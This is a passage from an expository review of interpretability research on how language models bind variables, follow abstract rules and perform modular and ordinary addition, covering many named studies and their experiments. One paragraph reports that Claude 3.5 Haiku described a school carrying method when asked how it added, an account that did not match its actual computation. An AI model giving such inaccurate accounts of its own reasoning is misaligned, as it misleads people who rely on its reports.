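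On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts like these:

- Base: "The jam is in box Z, the pen is in box Q, the cup is in box F, the key is in box M. Which box is the jam in?"
- Source: "The jam is in box Z, the cup is in box Q, the pen is in box M, the key is in box F. Which box is the pen in?"

The correct answer to the source is M. After the state at the last position moves from the source run to the base run, each mechanism predicts a different answer:

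| What the moved state contains | How the model would use it in the base prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Third" | Take the third box | F |
| *Pen* | Take the box that goes with the pen | Q |
| A pointer to M | Find M in the prompt | M |
| Nothing relevant | Answer the original question | Z |

In this design, a pointer to M and the answer M give the same result. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer did not occur in the base prompt. A pointer to a missing token cannot retrieve anything, but the model should still output an answer that has already been retrieved. Gemma-2-2b did not output the missing word when the intervention was at the layer just before retrieval, but it did when the intervention was one layer later. The later result shows that the model could output a word absent from the prompt, so the earlier state held a pointer.

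The researchers also blocked attention between selected tokens. Accuracy on the unmodified prompts was 98%. For questions like "What is in box Z?", blocking attention from the question's Z to the earlier Z and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions like "Which box is the jam in?", blocking attention from the question's *jam* to all the earlier items and boxes left accuracy at 90%. These results fit the account well, because the question contains the word *jam*, but the reflexive pointer has to come from the earlier text.

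### How much each mechanism explains

With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost completely when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism. Some matched none of the three predictions but tended to fall near the group the positional mechanism indicated, as if the model had encoded the position imprecisely, with an error of one or two groups.

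Word order determined which of the other mechanisms took over. Most tasks used groups of three elements, such as John, rock music and the piano in "John performed rock music on the piano". The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was the first element, the lexical mechanism dominated when it was the last, and both contributed when it was in the middle. The answer to the jam question is the last element of its group, so answering it would depend mainly on the lexical mechanism.

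Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × bell curve around the positional group
  + w_lex, if i is the lexical group
  + w_ref, if i is the reflexive group

The bell curve is wide for groups in the middle of the list and narrow for those near the ends. Each of the other two terms adds weight to only one group, and the amount depends on that group's position. The scores are then converted to probabilities. The table shows how closely several versions match Gemma-2-2b's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match.

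| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
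| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between their formula's average score of 0.95 and the 0.44 for an exact position, which represents the earlier view. This is a little unfair to the earlier view. The exact version puts all its probability on one group, so small misses lower its score sharply, and it scores below an uninformed baseline. A blurred position is a fairer comparison, and it scores between 0.69 and 0.84. The 0.95 also measures the fit to probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of groups, so the formula may predict individual answers less well.

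The overall pattern was consistent across nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the Qwen models, the positional mechanism grew stronger with size. In Gemma-2-2b, adding more filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal was almost gone for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

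### Separating order from name in an attention score

These interventions replace the whole state at the last position, so they don't show which parts of it attention uses. An attention head's score for a query and a key is a single number, so a high score for box Z could come from matching order, matching names or something else.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to separate these contributions. For each query, the method takes one key that matches it in the feature of interest and one that doesn't, with everything else equal. It multiplies every entry of the query by every entry of each key, averages the resulting grids over many examples, separately for matching and non-matching keys, and subtracts one average from the other.

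Suppose, as a toy case, that queries and keys have only two entries, one for order and one for name, and that each entry is 1 or −1. Let the query be (o, m). The matching key is (o, n) and the other is (−o, n). The difference between the two grids is

```
| o×o − o×(−o)    o×n − o×n |     | 2        0 |
| m×o − m×(−o)    m×n − m×n |  =  | 2×m×o    0 |
```

If order and name are unrelated across the examples, 2×m×o averages to zero, which removes the names and leaves only the 2 in the cell where the query's order meets the key's order. In a real head, a feature can be spread over many entries, and a standard matrix decomposition of the grid shows how many directions it occupies and which ones.

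Lee and colleagues checked the method on small attention heads trained on data with two known features. It recovered the right number of directions whenever the head had more than enough room for both features. Exchanging both features between two keys moved all of the attention from one token to the other. When the head was too small, the features overlapped and the count was wrong. They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B to find the subspaces in which attention heads encode binding features such as order and lexical identity. Because an attention score is a sum, the method can also measure how much each feature contributes to it and how much remains unexplained.

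A researcher still has to decide what counts as a feature when choosing the matching and non-matching keys. Lee and colleagues found that the small attention heads they studied sometimes divided a feature into several independent parts, so a subspace for "order" may not be a unit the model itself uses.

### Learning to bind from images

The balance between order and content can change with training. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models further trained on images often did better at retrieving facts from long texts, even though the test contained no images. On one such task, Qwen3-8B was right 62.6% of the time and its image-trained counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right 76.0% of the time.

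To find out why, they trained a 12-layer transformer on a two-step task. With the jam and the pen, an example would be: "The jam is red, the pen is blue. The jam is in box Z, the pen is in box Q. Which box is the red thing in?" The actual task used coloured shapes with item labels, and no training example had more than eight shapes. After training on text alone, the network made no mistakes on lists of up to eight shapes, but its accuracy averaged 37.2% on longer lists.

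Next, the network trained on the same task with pictures of the shapes instead of written descriptions, then returned to a mixture that was mostly text. Accuracy on longer written lists rose to 69.5%, although no training example had yet contained more than eight shapes.

Interventions modelled on those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that the text-only network relied almost entirely on position in its last layer. The image-trained network mostly matched content, and continued to do so on text. Buzeta and colleagues attribute the shift towards content to the design of image models, which are built to recognise an object wherever it appears, so its position is an unreliable guide to its identity.

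An image also takes up many more tokens than a short description, so the network might have benefited from practice with longer inputs. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by adding meaningless tokens to the text. Accuracy on longer lists rose to 57.5% without images and to 83.6% with them, so practice with longer inputs explains only part of the improvement. The details also varied with the image encoder and even with the random starting weights, so training on images doesn't lead to one fixed mechanism.

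Buzeta and colleagues call content-based binding "symbolic". This use of the word is narrower than Marcus's and could mislead, because a program that looks things up by position is just as symbolic. For example, a program that stores the boxes in a numbered list and returns the third one uses a variable, a binding and a general operation. The text-only network differed from such a program because its positional method failed on lists longer than those in its training.

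### Rules without names

The jam question names the item whose box the model must find, but some tasks require a variable that the text never names. For example, the next word in "jam pen jam, key cup key, fox hat" should be *fox* because the pattern is ABA. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues used such patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave language models two complete examples of ABA or ABB, made from random tokens, and a third to finish. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 95% right. Yang and colleagues propose that it does so in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

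1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work out the role of each word. At the second *jam*, such a head attends to the first *jam*, which has the same identity. It then copies the earlier word's place in the example and ignores the word itself. The result means "same as the first", or A.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look at the roles that ended the earlier examples and predict the next role, again A.
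3. *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the word that has role A in the unfinished example, which is *fox*.

The last stage needs *fox* to be bound to A, and Yang and colleagues assume that something like Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs does this, but they do not show it.

To find the first two kinds of heads, they used pairs of prompts in which the same words have different roles:

- Base: "jam pen jam, key cup key, fox hat" (ABA, so the answer is *fox*)
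- Source: "pen jam jam, cup key key, hat fox" (ABB, so the answer is also *fox*)

Each complete example ends with the same word in both prompts, but that word has role A in the base and role B in the source. If a head's output encodes the word, copying that output from the source to the base should not change the model's answer. If it encodes the role, the model should switch its answer to *hat*, the second word of the unfinished example, which is not the answer to either prompt.

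For retrieval heads, both prompts follow ABA and differ only in the order of the last two words, so the source ends with "hat fox" and its answer is *hat*. Moving the word now changes the answer, but moving the role does not.

The score for each edit is the change in the model's preference for the new answer over the old one:

score = (new − old after the edit) − (new − old before the edit)

"New" and "old" are the model's raw scores for the two words. If *hat* starts at 2 and *fox* at 8, and the edit changes them to 6 and 5, the score is 1 − (−6) = 7.

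The effects appeared where the three-stage account predicts. Roles mattered at the last word of each complete example in early layers, and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. The word itself mattered at the end of the prompt in later layers. A fairly small number of heads produced these effects, and they attended mostly to the expected words.

### Do the codes ignore the words?

If the first two stages use variables, their outputs should not depend on the specific words in the prompt. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads of each kind across many prompts. If an output encodes only the role, "jam pen jam" and "key cup key" should give similar vectors, while "jam pen jam" and "pen jam jam" should give different ones, even though both end with *jam*.

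The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly followed this pattern. But outputs for prompts with the same word in the relevant place were also more alike than the roles alone would predict, so they retained some information about the word. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates the three-stage design. They suggest that this retained information could help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form.

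They also removed heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to do comparable damage. This shows that the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task. It is weaker evidence that those heads are specifically for abstract rules, because the low-scoring heads may be unimportant for most tasks. The ablations and the edits that identified the heads each used only 20 prompts.

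The symbolic induction heads, which carry out the second stage, seem to be distinct from ordinary induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. The scores for the two kinds of heads were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.13). The symbolic induction heads' scores correlated much more strongly (0.82) with those of heads that produce *function vectors*, which summarise the task that a prompt demonstrates.

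Yang and colleagues tested 13 models in all, and added letter-string and verbal analogies to the ABA and ABB task. They found robust evidence for the three stages in the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, but not in the GPT-2 models. In their conference slides, they report that the GPT-2 models often failed the task and rarely had symbol abstraction heads, and that different tasks may use different heads for the same three stages. If so, a model may have several copies of an operation that a programmer would write once.

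Wessel found in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* that the three stages already work before a model has seen enough examples to be accurate. Moving activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with a single example. With no examples, injecting a function vector raised accuracy to 86%, but only if the retrieval stage was intact. The vector evidently replaced the second stage, and the third stage could use a role supplied from outside, much as a line of code can use a variable set by hand.

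A network can apply such a rule without all three stages. Li and Webb's small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. At the final position, the network kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role. A rotation that depended on the rule then moved the correct word into the subspace from which the network reads its answer.

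### How program-like are these mechanisms?

Every mechanism here has something that can serve as an instance, such as the letter Z or the word *fox*. The mechanisms differ more in their variables and bindings, and each departs differently from what a program would do.

| Mechanism | What acts as the variable | What binds a value to it | Unlike a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding IDs | A label shared by a pair | The label's vector, added to both members | Similar labels cause confusion |
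| Positional lookup, including lookbacks | A place, such as "first box" | An address next to the value | The place becomes vague in the middle of a long list |
| Lexical lookup | None beyond the word in the question | The item's name, available at the box | Filler text weakens the match |
| Reflexive lookup | A pointer to a token | A copy of the pointer at the token's partner | Its influence depends on word order |
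| Three-stage rule following | A role, A or B | Probably a label next to the word | The role's code retains traces of the word |

The evidence for a variable is weakest for lexical lookup. It resembles a dictionary in a programming language, which returns whatever is stored under a name, but a simple associative memory could do the same by linking *jam* to Z, without representing "the item in question". The positional, reflexive and three-stage mechanisms use pointers. The experiments show this unusually clearly for the positional and three-stage mechanisms, because moving a pointer to a new prompt makes the model retrieve a value that was not the answer in either run. For the reflexive mechanism, the evidence is that a pointer to a word missing from the new prompt retrieves nothing.

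There is less evidence about operations. Most of these studies concern finding a value and copying it, and a second operation studied is predicting the next role in a pattern. Using random tokens rules out familiar word associations, but the tokens still come from the model's vocabulary, so the model may have learned to copy each one separately. Calculating with the retrieved values is a separate operation, and researchers disagree about how language models do even simple arithmetic.

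The mixture that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found can be read in two ways. The first is that the model doesn't run a lookup program. A program would use a single variable to determine which box to return, but Gemma-2-2b adds up several signals, whose weights depend on word order and position in the list. For a list of 20, the formula describing this has 44 fitted numbers, while a program could do the lookup in one line. When the signals conflict, the model sometimes names a box that none of them points to, because it is near the right place.

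On the other reading, the signals are redundant. They agree on every ordinary prompt, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues edited the hidden state so that two of them pointed to the same answer, Gemma consistently gave it. The signals conflict only in states that researchers assemble from two different prompts, and perhaps no text would ever produce such a state. The simple lookup would then be the right description of the algorithm, and the mixture would be a detail of how the model carries it out. One would expect something like this under McCoy and colleagues' limitivism.

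The readings predict different mistakes on ordinary prompts. Backups should make errors rare, whereas a vote that includes a blurred position should lead a model to confuse neighbouring boxes in long lists. Buzeta and colleagues' text-only network failed on unedited lists of more than eight shapes, which clearly favours the first reading for that network. For language models, the link between the blurred position and ordinary errors is still tentative. On a simpler task, where the prompt states which city each person lives in, the Qwen3-VL models found the right city about 98% of the time among 400 such statements, so whatever mixture they use works almost as well as a program for that kind of lookup.

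## One function, many algorithms and many locations

Two networks could both swap values correctly while running different programs, such as the two in the first section. They could also run the same program but store the value of *a* in different units. In either case, a careful researcher could describe each network correctly. A single network that passes every test for both programs is a bigger problem for Marcus's question, because the tests can't show which one it runs. Researchers have found all three situations in small networks.

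### Clocks and pizzas

The best-studied case of different algorithms computing the same function is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer performed modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the *clock* and described a second one.

On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 3 = 1. The clock method places the numbers 30° apart on a circle, so that each number is a vector with two entries:

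```
10 = (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.50, −0.87)
 3 = (cos 90°,  sin 90°)  = (0.00,  1.00)
```

It then adds the angles by multiplying entries of one vector by entries of the other:

```
cos(300° + 90°) = 0.50 × 0.00 − (−0.87) × 1.00 = 0.87
sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87) × 0.00 + 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50
```

The result, (0.87, 0.50), is the point at 30°, where the number 1 sits. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on how close c is to this point. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers,

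score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer, 1, scores 1.00. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. Trained networks use several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on others.

The *pizza* method starts with the same circle but averages the two vectors. The average of the vectors for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15°, which is half the angle of 1 (30°). The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1 on a clock face, but their average is at 195°, directly across the centre from 15°. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 1, because 390° is one full turn plus 30°.

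A network can approximate the doubling of an angle with absolute values instead of multiplication, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value, one for x and one for −x. The clock method has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do.

The two methods also score answers differently. The pizza score has an extra factor:

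score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is 0.97 for 6 and 7, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers opposite each other on the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network that uses the pizza algorithm needs several circles to make up for this weakness.

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with all attention weights fixed at the same value. In the fixed-attention network they examined, confidence in the correct answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were. When they limited this network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three,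 whereas the network with ordinary attention needed only three to reach 100%.

Zhong and colleagues could push training from one method to the other by changing the proportions of the two kinds of attention. A higher proportion of ordinary attention favoured clocks, and wider networks needed a higher proportion before they switched. But only about a third of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left mostly unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the pizza account also treated the feedforward block as a black box. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the block doubles the angle only by running it on every input.

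### One algorithm in two versions?

The clock and pizza algorithms may be less different than they appear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a positive whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

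The theorem can't split up 59, because 59 is prime. However, a unit that responds to a wave on one circle is active for a group of answers that are close together on that circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an *approximate coset*. Because each circle arranges the numbers differently, the groups from different circles overlap mainly at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a clear winner grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern.

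To test the description, McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer units with simple formulas, each the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Multilayer perceptrons and both kinds of transformer kept their accuracy across a wide range of training settings. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to learn circles that match exact remainders. McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list.

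Many of the same researchers later went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the inputs to a group of first-layer units formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Adding two points on a circle, as in the pizza method, produces this disc. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

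That is good evidence about the first layer. But Zhong and colleagues had measured the final scores, where the two kinds of network did differ. On a scale where 0 means the distance between the numbers fully determines the score of the correct answer, and values near 1 mean it hardly matters, their pizza example was at 0.17 and their clock example at 0.85. Networks can therefore share a geometry at one stage and still treat the same inputs differently at the end. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithm should include.

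The dispute matters less for Marcus's question, because on all these accounts a general geometric operation covers all 3,481 pairs of numbers below 59. The networks memorise where each of the 59 numbers belongs on the circles, but not the sums.

### Matrices or matching places

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements with a reversible way of combining any two of them. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of small network on this second group and described the trained network quite differently.

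*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the network with representation theory, a branch of mathematics that represents the elements of a group as matrices. Multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the clock. In the main example, scores based on two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output, and removing the rest did not worsen its performance.

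Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. In their account, the units sort shuffles into *cosets*, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 1 to place 3. Suppose the network has to decide whether two shuffles together move the card in place 1 to place 5:

1. The first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to some middle place. The unit represents the five possibilities as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
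2. The second shuffle brings a card from some middle place to place 5. The unit represents these possibilities by the opposite numbers, −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.
3. The unit adds the two numbers. They cancel only if the middle places match, in which case the card ends up in place 5.

A second unit with the signs reversed responds to the negative sums, as in the hand-built network in the third section. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final place identify the whole shuffle.

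Unlike the matrix account, this account predicts that replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should help. If all that matters is whether a sum is zero, one unit could then detect a mismatch in either direction. When Stander and colleagues made this replacement in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. They also proved that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with those of the matrix method, so the correlation that Chughtai and colleagues had found fits both accounts.

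Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, took a step towards reconciling the two explanations. They found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, which both teams had missed. They then judged explanations by turning each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network. Trying every input gives a perfect guarantee but requires no understanding, so a good explanation should provide a strong guarantee with less computation. Theirs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input, but left too much unexplained to guarantee this for the rest. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

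Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights relied on different sets of matrices and learned them in different orders. They call this *weak universality*, meaning that the same principles apply to every network but the details are arbitrary. If they are right, a detailed description of how one network works won't carry over to another, even one trained on the same task.

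### Thousands of explanations for one network

In the shuffle dispute, further experiments favoured one account over the other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, examined whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation when researchers can check every candidate. The task was XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and solved the task perfectly.

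Méloux and colleagues searched the network in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every subset of the network's units and connections on its own and counted those that still computed XOR perfectly as perfect circuits. For each perfect circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with their activations. The algorithm-first search began with two ways of building XOR from simpler gates. For each, they looked for groups of units that could represent its intermediate results with an IIA of 100%. They counted a mapping as *minimal* only if no other mapping covered the same activations and more, to avoid counting trivial variants.

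They then repeated the searches with networks of different sizes, trained on various logic gates. The table gives the results for the first network and the median number of explanations for the smallest and largest sizes.

| Search | First XOR network | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 perfect circuits, with 535.8 interpretations each on average | 38 | 910,000 |
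| Algorithm first | 159 perfect minimal mappings for two algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

The first network had more than 45,000 explanations from one search and 159 from the other, and both candidate algorithms fitted perfectly. Of all the networks in the size experiment, fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers of explanations are higher, because the team skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

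A unit in another of their XOR networks can be read as two different logic gates. To read a unit as a gate, a researcher has to choose a boundary between the activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. With the boundary at −0.003, this unit was a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. With the boundary at 0.321, it was a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. The choice also affects how the researcher can read the units in the next layer, so the possible interpretations multiply.

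Some of this variety comes from the rules of the search. The unit's activation evidently falls as the number of 1s in the input rises, so a person might say that it counts the 1s. Both gates simplify that description because the search allowed only two values per unit. Perfect circuits can also overlap heavily, since one may be another plus some parts that make no difference. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions. But XOR has only four inputs, which gives 16 combinations of base and source to test, and a candidate can pass 16 tests by luck far more easily than thousands.

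Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they went from one task to four, but didn't change significantly beyond that. They suggest that a network with more to do uses its units more efficiently. A language model has far more to do than any of these networks, which may reduce the number of explanations, but its many more components also create more opportunities to find a match.

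Nobody can list all the circuits of a large network, so the team searched only the small final layers of one. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units, followed by several much smaller layers, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The small layers contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Each can complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209. The problem therefore doesn't disappear with real images, although the ambiguous part was again tiny and the task was easy.

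### How language models add

Three accounts of how language models do simple addition appeared within about a year. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described the mechanism as a *bag of heuristics*. They found feedforward units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and make the corresponding answers more likely. The combined effect of many such units is usually the correct sum, which no single unit can produce.

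Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized models use trigonometry to add. In their account, a model places each number on several circles, including one that repeats every 10 numbers and another that repeats every 100, and on a line according to its size. It then adds the numbers with a version of the clock method.

Researchers at Anthropic traced the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku the same year and found parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the answer, and another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which did not accurately describe its computation.

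These accounts could largely describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives its last digit. A unit that responds to answers ending in 5 therefore corresponds to one part of that circle, and a unit that responds to a range of answers corresponds to a stretch of the line. The heuristics might then be how individual units carry out the trigonometry, while the pathways show more coarsely where information goes.

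The clock and heuristics explanations differ on whether the model has a general operation for addition. If it uses the clock method, then shifting the representation of 36 to where 37 belongs should raise the answer by 1, whatever the other number is. A collection of separate heuristics might behave this way for common sums and fail for others. Distinguishing the two would require systematic edits over many pairs of numbers, and the mechanism could vary between models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may add differently.

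The last-digit pathway could be a table with 100 rows, like the one for swapping digits, and the method could still be symbolic. School arithmetic also relies on memorised sums of single digits, but it applies them in the same way to every column and stores the carry from one column to the next. To judge whether a language model's method is symbolic, we therefore need to know what the model does with the table's output.

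### Different algorithms for different inputs

Two algorithms each fitted the XOR network on every input. A network may instead follow one algorithm on some inputs and another on the rest. In 2025, Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger proposed a method for such cases in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

For example, one algorithm for adding three numbers adds x and y and then z, while another adds y and z and then x. They give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ, so interchange interventions can distinguish the algorithms. Suppose that in tests on 100 inputs, the network behaves like the first algorithm on 60 and like the second on 30. Neither algorithm describes the whole network well. A combined description uses each algorithm for the inputs it matches and leaves the other 10 unexplained.

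Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on two toy tasks and found that such combinations described it more accurately than a single algorithm did. They also found a trade-off between IIA and the number of inputs explained, which a single average does not show.

A description that combines several algorithms can fit almost any behavior if it includes enough of them and can assign inputs to them freely, but it then becomes a list of special cases. The description is more convincing if a simple rule predicts which algorithm the network will use on new inputs. The description of the variable-binding transformer that used a shortcut when the answer was on line 1 meets this standard, because we can see where the answer is before running the network.

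### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many explanations fit one network, it might be easier to test whether two networks share an explanation than to identify it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes such a test, based on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

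Nobody can collect all the networks that implement an unknown algorithm, so the test produces a sample of them:

1. Find components of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter these components at random to make variants, which should still run the same algorithm.
3. Measure how well a linear map can convert the hidden states of one network into those of another.
4. Check whether a variant of network A is closer to A than network B is, and do the same for a variant of B.
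5. Repeat many times.

If A and B run the same algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. If they run different algorithms, it should nearly always be closer. With s as the number of times a network was closer to its own variant (or equally close), and n as the number of rounds,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Each round has two comparisons. Over 100 rounds, s = 100 gives a congruity of 1, which indicates a shared algorithm, and s = 200 gives a congruity of 0.

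Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known programs. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six programs sort the list, and the other two count to find duplicates. They compiled each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with the technique Gupta and colleagues used to build their benchmark. Congruity was high for networks that shared a program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how similar two programs are.

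They then compared language models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be *Mary*. Earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

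But shared origins could also explain both results. All 100 variants of a program descend from the same compiled network, and models within a family share much of their design and training, so their hidden states might be similar whatever algorithms they run. A more convincing test would use networks that learned the same algorithm independently, such as clock networks from separate training runs. The choice of alterations matters too, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge, because it determines the level of detail at which two networks must match to count as sharing an algorithm. The test also can't answer Marcus's question by itself, because it can show that two networks work alike but not whether either is symbolic.

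### Is one explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider whether the lack of a unique explanation matters. On a pragmatic view it doesn't, as long as an explanation lets people predict and control what the network does. An engineer fixing a model's addition errors may not care which of two equally good explanations she uses. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but give the same predictions.

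The comparison with physics offers limited reassurance because the two physical formulations agree on every possible experiment, while rival explanations of a network may have agreed only on the few interventions tried so far. Setting two variables at once or using inputs outside the original set might distinguish the explanations, as replacing ReLU with an absolute value did for the shuffle networks.

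Marcus's question can also be answered without a unique explanation, as long as the surviving explanations agree on whether the network uses variables and general operations. If all of them involve these, the network is symbolic whichever one is correct, but if some are lookup tables, the question remains open. XOR can't be used to distinguish a general rule from a lookup table, because its complete table has only four rows and leaves no new values to which a rule could apply.

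Another reply is that researchers should choose the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt this is enough. Simplicity didn't single out one candidate in their experiments, and they see no good reason to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more unit. Simplicity also depends on the available vocabulary. For example, the unit that was either a NAND or a NOR gate has a simpler description if the description can use counts.

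The accuracy guarantees for shuffle networks offer a more objective way to judge simplicity, because an explanation scores better if it saves computation and worse for every detail it gets wrong. But an explanation can support a good guarantee without matching the network's internal steps, and the method has so far worked only on very small networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend combining several criteria. One is evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out have no effect, which strict training provided for the benchmark networks. This criterion would rule out circuits that work in isolation but contribute little to the full network, though it wouldn't decide between two algorithms that both account for all the parts that matter.

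## When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues found their many explanations by checking every candidate in a tiny network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can handle larger networks because it trains an alignment map to make a single candidate fit. But a flexible enough map can learn to carry out part of the algorithm itself. A high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) may then be mostly due to the map and provide very little evidence about the network.

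### Probes and control tasks

Interpretability researchers first encountered this problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a network's hidden state. Suppose a hidden state contains the vectors of two objects, and a probe learns to predict whether the objects match. A linear probe can't compare arbitrary vectors, so its success would suggest that the network has already compared them. If the probe has hidden layers, it could do the comparison itself, and its success would show only that the state contains both objects.

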